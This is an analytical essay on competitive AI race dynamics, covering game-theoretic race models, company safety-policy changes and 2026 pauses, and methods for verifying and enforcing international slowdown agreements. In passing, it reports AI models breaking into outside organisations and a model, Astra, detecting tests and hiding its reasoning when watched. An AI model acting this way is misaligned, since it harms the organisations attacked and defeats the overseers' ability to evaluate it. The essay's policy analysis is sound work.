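"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Each team chooses a safety level equal to μ divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in determining who wins, and an enmity of 1 means a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If μ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Teams take less care when there are more rivals because a team's own recklessness can only hurt it if it wins, and it wins less often.

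### Why knowing more can be dangerous

When teams know only their own capability, a strong team expects to win and so can be careful, while a weak one takes more risks. The equilibrium safety level is *c* ÷ (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1).

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore deter the challenge only by keeping its own safety at or below Δ ÷ *e*. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) lowers its safety to 0.1 and so accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

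The table applies their formulas with enmity at 1.

| μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when μ is 8 and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

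Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk in most rows. A reckless winner is likely under secrecy only if every team is weak, but when capabilities are public it is likely whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which happens much more often. When teams are less hostile, more knowledge can lower the risk instead. For two teams with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

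In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing, because they could count their staff and computers but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare themselves on public leaderboards within days of a release, and OpenAI's published perplexity scores make this even easier.

The percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies, and the model leaves out luck by assuming that the team with the best score always wins.

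### Luck, losers and repeated choices

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state whose net score is ahead by some lead wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the state in front wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 60. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

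In general, more decisive races are more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety gives a larger chance of victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with two very hostile states, this happens when *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness makes the race safer, since a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to sacrifice safety, and one that is close behind can't be sure that doing so would win the race. So the 2013 model doesn't show that developers should hide their progress.

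Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as one illustration of their model. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

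Their account of the atomic bomb is closer to what AI companies are doing. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Once a bomb looked achievable, the Americans began to keep their results secret. AI researchers also used to publish most of their methods, but Anthropic now withholds its explanation of why its research has sped up.

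Both models start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption, they find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's. Each state bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so each does too little. This version seems to fit AI better. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September 2026. None of these companies had won the race, and several of the break-ins happened during security tests.

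*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach general AI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. A country that accelerates while its rival does not therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*.

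Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the gain is 16. If *c* is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with 50 on average instead of the 60 it would have had at the normal pace. If *c* is 30, a country with a cautious rival prefers to be cautious too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it accelerates as well, because it will lose the 30 either way. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma.

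In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint also becomes harder to maintain as general AI gets closer. The countries collect ordinary returns from AI in every round until general AI arrives. When *c* is 10 and general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable as long as the normal pace earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn 6 more.

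At present the ordinary returns probably favour speed, since a company with a better model attracts customers and investors. If accelerating alone earned 1 more per round, caution would be stable at the 90% figure only if *c* were above 25. These calculations assume that each country keeps to one pace. If each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other accelerates, they can remain cautious more easily, provided that general AI is far enough away and both do better when both go slowly than when both go fast.

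### One optimist is enough

Developers can make this kind of mistake without being greedy or hostile. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each honestly assess whether it is safe to go ahead with a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The developer most likely to go ahead is the one that most overestimates the system's safety.

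Real developers' errors are not independent, because they use similar tests and sometimes hire the same evaluators. If all five relied on one flawed test and always reached the same verdict, the chance that anyone wrongly went ahead would fall to 10%, but in those cases all five would go ahead and none could warn the others. Errors may also be correlated only because some decisions are harder for every developer. If half of the decisions are easy enough that no developer errs, and each developer errs 20% of the time on the other half, the chance of at least one error is 34%.

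Independent judgement is much more useful if developers decide together. If each of the five has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they go ahead only when at least three think it safe, the chance of a wrong decision is under 1% when their errors are independent. It is 10% when they all share the same error. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested a principle of conformity, under which a developer who could act alone should first give weight to what the group would decide.

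Competition works against such deference. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, RogerDearnaley explained why Anthropic might reasonably keep going. A company that thinks its own hurried superintelligence has about an 80% chance of going well, and a rival's only 60%, would expect stopping alone to make a bad outcome more likely. The reasoning is valid, but two rivals can each believe this about themselves, and at least one of them must be wrong.

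### When a pause serves a state's own interest

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its most hated rival, though most people would consider extinction much worse. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues change this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and find that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its mathematics is short enough to check. Two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

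Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1. If a rival wins safely, the other state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both lose *C* in a catastrophe. Racing has a safety level *s* of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on expert surveys. Pausing has a safety level of 1. The parameter σ represents luck and works like the reciprocal of the decisiveness *m*, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.

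If two equally capable states both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it gets a boost of (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, or 1.5, which raises its chance of winning to 82%. The table shows what each state can expect when *W* is 1.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
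| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

Whatever its rival does, a state does better by racing if the harm from a catastrophe is 1, and by pausing if it is 10. If the harm is 5, each state does best by matching the other's choice.

The appendix of the paper gives the exact thresholds. At parity, neither state wants to break a mutual pause once

*C* ≥ ½ × *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−1.5)) − 1

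which is about 1.6. Pausing against a rival that continues to race pays only when

*C* ≥ ½ × *s* × *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (exp(1.5) − 1) − 1

which is about 8.9. Between these values, everything depends on what each state expects the other to do. If catastrophe costs 2, a state should pause only if it sees at least a 79% chance that its rival will. If it costs 5, a 20% chance is enough. Governments that take the danger more seriously therefore need less trust in each other.

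Several assumptions make the lower threshold look easier to reach than it probably is. The most important is what "pause" means. When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins and builds a perfectly safe superintelligence, so pausing is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows on unequal states and on a smaller advantage use the paper's own equations, and the other rows extend them.

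| Assumption | A mutual pause is stable when *C* is at least |
|---|---|
| As in the paper, at parity | 1.6 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 |
| One state ahead by 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Five equal states instead of two | 3.1 |
| Pausing costs as much time but leaves a 5% risk | 2.7 |
| Pausing costs as much time but leaves a 10% risk | 6.0 |
| Nobody builds anything during a pause, and each state values this at 0.5 | 2.3 |

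If one state is ahead, the laggard has more to gain from cutting corners, so *C* must reach 2.8 for the laggard but only 0.4 for the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

The higher threshold, 8.9, depends on a pausing state still having an 18% chance of finishing first. If pausing means stopping completely, a state that races alone is certain to win. The world then faces the same 15% risk whether or not the other state races, so a state never gains by pausing against a racing rival, however terrible the catastrophe.

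In the model, each state also moves only once. Real governments can restart their programmes, so a state that pauses alone loses less if it would notice its rival's cheating within weeks.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite the 2023 pause letter, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. This evidence is selective, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and openly encourages superintelligence.

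Companies are a harder case than states. Shareholders lose at most what they invested, whether the company goes bankrupt because a rival won or because its own AI caused a disaster. A company that cared only about its shareholders' money would therefore have a *C* close to zero and would race. But a disaster would also harm its managers and staff, and many say they worry about one, so actual companies presumably fall somewhere in between.

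### What companies have promised

In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

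The argument for such a clause is sensible when the danger is misuse. Once criminals can use a rival's model to break into hospitals, restricting an equally capable model protects the hospitals much less. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each additional poorly controlled system is another chance for something to go wrong. And if several companies had such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards, even if each stayed a little stricter than the one before.

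Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, since in their model the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows.

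These two changes are the most direct evidence that competition affects safety, because the companies made their precautions depend on what rivals do. The changes show what the companies are prepared to do under pressure, which may differ from what they end up doing.

### What the pauses cost

Both companies have also slowed down several times while their rivals were close behind. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. In September it paused most work on its strongest models again, and on the 28th it stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work around the end of August, then announced the delay to its next model and the 14-day rule in November.

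| Decision | What the company gave up | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model, February to June 2026 | Four months without a release and, according to Amodei, much of a lead of several months | The release date, but not when the model was ready |
| OpenAI pauses its largest training run, August | A few weeks | OpenAI's own announcement |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | One release (GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later) | That the model did not appear |
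| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks on one training run | A disclosure to investors, without dates |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule, November | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capability research | No announced log or audit |

The six-week delay could weaken Anthropic's competitive position. It would use up half of a three-month lead, and if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in three months. But Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so it can use the time and chips to improve models it has already trained, which is where much of the recent progress has come from. It also released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so its customers had a new product during the delay.

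Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished training one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The disclosure in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there carries legal risk. According to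 The Straits Times, the company says it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. The evaluators it has given access could confirm the dates if the company let them publish their findings.

The 14-day rule would cause much less delay. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and superintelligence, an assumption he considers optimistic. At 14 days each, the rule would add 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

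OpenAI released Astra in September, after a pause in August, even though testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe. According to 80,000 Hours, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. A company with no rivals might have kept testing, or it might still have released the model if its managers thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

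That uncertainty affects the whole record, because every frontier developer has competitors and there is none without them to use as a comparison. Poorly isolated test systems, which led to several of the year's break-ins, can result from haste or from ordinary incompetence. The pauses count against the bleakest version of the race model, in which close rivals abandon nearly all precautions. Developers may keep some precautions because accidents hurt a company long before anybody wins the race. OpenAI's agents attacked a real business, and a company that lets this happen can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The race models leave out these consequences, which give developers a selfish reason to be careful, but mainly about accidents that other people can see. Google, for example, disclosed its model's break-ins at three companies four months after they happened, and only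 after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

Most of the pauses were also short, and most followed an incident or an alarming test result. After Anthropic's first slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

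Pausing will set a company back further if AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. A company that stops for a month today falls roughly a month behind, but if AI had greatly sped up a rival's research, the company would fall much further behind and might be unable to catch up.

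## Whether a slowdown can be agreed and enforced

A company or country that slows down will want proof that its rivals have slowed down too. To prove that it has no secret project, a government must account for every place where one might be, which is harder than proving it has a capability by demonstrating it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how far rival states could overcome this problem, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and trust.

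### What inspectors could see

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of the three to monitor because chips are physical objects. Nobody can prove that a dataset has not been copied, and a new training method may be short enough to write in a few pages or for one engineer to remember. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100s, with their cooling, draw roughly 150 megawatts, so the buildings and power lines that serve them are visible in satellite images. Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory, since few companies can make advanced AI chips and those companies depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

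Counting chips also helps expose what a country has not declared. Suppose factories have made ten million advanced chips, and inspectors can match 9.9 million of them to lawful work. Unless there is a secret factory, a hidden project can have at most 100,000. That is still far more than it would need to break the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which limits training to 10²⁴ operations. At the speed they assume, 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in under three hours, and 1,000 would reach it in twelve days. To enforce a limit this strict, inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip.

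A developer might instead hide a large training run inside monitored data centres by splitting it into a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues think random checks would catch this. If inspectors examine one job in a hundred, the chance they miss all thousand is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This assumes they would recognise a forbidden job.

Rules about algorithms are much harder to check because inspectors would have to watch researchers, which Harack and colleagues consider probably infeasible. The problem matters because better training methods let a cheat do more with the same hidden chips. Work on it continues, for example in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

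### Verification methods and their readiness

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Some can be used from outside the country, some need its permission, and some need rules about the hardware. The table follows roughly that order.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
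|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | Large undeclared sites | In use, but a poor guide to what the computers are doing |
| Interviews with staff | Hidden projects and their purpose | Quick to set up, but unreliable alone |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the chips and wiring match the declaration | Possible now, but not continuous |
| Confidential computing on existing chips | Whether an agreed program ran on the right data | Available on some leading chips |
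| Recorders in network equipment | What data passed between chips | Perhaps several months to build, but untried at scale |
| New controls inside chips | Whether each chip obeys a rule | Several years |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today and as having the longest record in other treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, combines visits with material accounts, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. An AI inspectorate would need many staff to do the same. The strictest audits, with surprise visits and destructive tests on sample chips, are not yet feasible.

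New controls inside chips would take longest because an advanced chip is among the most complicated things people make. Nvidia or its Chinese rival Huawei might have to help design the controls. A government could not check a finished chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Recorders outside the chip can use older, simpler electronics, which both sides could inspect or even manufacture together.

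Inspection can also reveal too much. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. An army that runs AI on its chips won't want a rival to know where all the chips are, and a company won't want to show its training methods to a competitor's government.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to check computations while keeping most of this secret. When a data centre trains a model, trusted hardware makes a short digital fingerprint of the code and data, which reveals nothing about their content. Later the owner takes the code and data to a neutral data centre that both countries helped build and guard. If their fingerprint matches the original, the material is genuine. A program that both sides have read then tests whether the training broke any rule and reports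 only the result. The inspecting country can keep some of its test questions secret so the owner can't prepare a model to pass them.

Some of the technology needed to verify an agreement already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on each other's private data without seeing the data. It relied on confidential computing, a feature of some Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to resist the United States or China, and he would not rely on it if either tried hard to break it.

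Even perfect records would cover only the computers connected to the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops the network method, excludes undeclared computers from its scope. Governments would need to combine several methods, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, warns that a bad combination could create new weaknesses. Governments could practise by enforcing export controls, using video inspections to confirm that chips are where the buyer said they were. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as relatively established.

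Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI inside weapons, which move around and which armies keep secret. Their estimate is about engineering and assumes that governments want a verification system. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, that system will not be ready in time, so an early agreement would have to rely on visits, satellites and informants.

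### How long an agreement could last

Inspectors must also find a violation while there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how that time changes during a pause. He models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, which advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In his baseline, learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. The follower has less left to learn as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six.

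If both countries stop, their models stay the same distance apart, but in Gan's example each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner. It needs 12 months if it begins on the first day of the pause and 8.6 months if it begins a year later. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would find the first project in time but not the second.

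To find out when an agreement would fail, Gan assigns each country invented payoffs. It gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody stops it in time. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only 1.0. When the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q*

on average. This equals 2.5 when *q* is about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss it two times out of three.

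As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep *q* at 32%. They make discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of a discovery within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*m* × *w*). To keep that chance at 32%, *m* must be 0.383 ÷ *w*. Each country pays 27 × *m* for monitoring and gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will pay at most 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What each country still gains |
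|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it means that neither country signs. If each country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

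Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind but relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost, no agreement is then possible. The countries can gain time by also promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check it. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and extends the agreement to month 25.5. Stopping the growth of computing power would help more. In Gan's equations, the time to catch up shrinks only because the secret project has more chips, so a treaty that froze the stock of chips would keep that time from shrinking, at least until the cheat found better algorithms.

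The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on payoffs that Gan calls illustrative, so it is not a forecast. Under his scenario's own figures, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat to restart is then no longer believable, because the honest country would rather let its rival cheat than join such a race. No inspection can deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

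Deterrence is also a low standard when a single violation could be fatal. To cut the chance of missing a secret project from 68% to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost about 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay.

Some proposals need a pause much longer than any of these. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, halt AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. By Gan's figures, such a pause would need much cheaper monitoring, tight limits on chips, or a detection standard that becomes stricter every year.

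### Sabotage instead of trust

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who has since taken charge of Meta's AI work. They don't expect a voluntary moratorium to hold, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to produce superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

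The threats would rise in steps. A government first spies on the rival project. Next it secretly damages the work, perhaps by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. If that fails, it openly launches a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that it can bomb the site. The early steps are modelled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. A state could try to protect its project by burying the data centre, but this would take three to five times as long as building on the surface, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

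Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and only needs careful maintenance. They say governments should make the steps of escalation clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and should build large data centres far from cities. Governments should also let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. In this way the threat of sabotage could lead to the verification that a treaty needs. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades.

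One danger is that the attacked country retaliates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the milder steps may stop working. If AI makes data centres very hard to hack and spies easy to catch, only missile strikes remain, and it is dangerous to rely on a threat that a country can carry out only by bombing a nuclear power.

Each side also has to see the other's project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says stability depends on this and on each side being able to do enough damage. Satellites can detect data centres but not improvements in algorithms, and a project that had begun to improve itself rapidly might finish before a rival noticed. Covert sabotage is safe for the attacker because training runs often go wrong by themselves, but an engineer who mistakes an attack for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on.

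Past sabotage mostly delayed weapons programmes. Iran replaced its centrifuges after Stuxnet, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite American cyberattacks on its programme. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. Several companies have said for years that they want to build superintelligence, yet there is no public evidence that a government has sabotaged any of them to prevent it. Either governments don't yet believe the companies, or the threat of sabotage is weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose.

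*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions an alternative to treaties and threats. The United States might not need China's cooperation if it kept its lead through strict export controls and very good security for its models. Like the lead Amodei wants to protect, this lead would last only until somebody caught up or stole the models.

### What governments have agreed so far

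President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as an agreement under which the companies police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An auditor might help the public find out whether a company keeps its promises, but none of the three measures would make a company slow down. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

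Four days before the accord, the United States announced that it and China would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin regular talks. They planned their next exchange for November. The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese statement calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit anyone's research. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

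Amodei has ranked possible next agreements between the two countries by feasibility, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He considers a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. However, improvements in a model are harder to count than missiles, and a country that broke the speed limit could use its improved models to make further progress faster, an advantage that breaking a missile limit did not bring.

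By the end of November, the most detailed proposals still came from companies, and both Amodei's and OpenAI's needed others to adopt them. The tighter American rules on Chinese companies' access to chips may lengthen the American lead, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the United States wants a joint slowdown.

### Slowing down at home

A government can also regulate its own developers first. The AI Futures Project set out this route in *How to Pace the US Frontier* (August 2026). In the group's worked example, which Gan uses, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses every human expert, and that period has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. These numbers are the group's judgments, not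 measurements.

Gan then asks what happens if a foreign follower keeps racing. In his model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries go at full speed, and some rules raise it.

| What the leading country does | Chance of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% |
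| Makes researchers use an older model | 87% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The last two rules do badly because they slow the leader near the end, when models are most dangerous, and give the follower time to catch up. The rule about older models resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period, though Gan tests only his own version of it. A slowdown spread over the whole period, or taken early as a pause, does much better. However, the table is based on the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. If the follower finishes anyway, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with racing and still 94% with the 12-month pause. In that case, domestic rules achieve little unless the follower also takes more care.

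Companies could act before any legislature does. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, calls their position a prisoner's dilemma. The stock market adds to the pressure, and AI shares fell in the week after two of the companies called for restraint. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American national income in 2027, so a joint slowdown would affect far more people than the companies' shareholders.

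An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to delay better models looks much like that. Safety motives may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies defending a slowdown on safety grounds would be making a similar argument.

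The law allows companies to lobby together for a statute, and each may adopt a safety measure by itself. That supports Altman's view, reported by ABC News, that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it works on safety. It doesn't settle whether the companies could agree on a common pace. Congress could make a private agreement unnecessary by passing a rule that binds everyone. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government approved such an agreement for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

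### Three earlier attempts at restraint

Supporters of an AI treaty cite nuclear arms control more than any other precedent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in less than four years. Each country inspected the other's bases and stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Because the treaty banned a whole class of missile, finding even one would prove a violation. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and the treaty ended. Russia denied the accusation.

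The treaty shows that bitter enemies can verify an agreement for decades, but it left both countries with thousands of other nuclear weapons, and neither had to give up what it thought it needed to survive. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that, on a pessimistic reading of the record, no agreement has ever seriously restrained a military technology that was decisive and had no substitute. Superintelligence would be such a technology if its builders are right.

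The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. The great powers accepted this partly because they thought secret violations would not threaten them much. Richard Nixon, who ended the American programme, reportedly said that if anybody used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Inspections would also have exposed the trade secrets of ordinary biotechnology companies.

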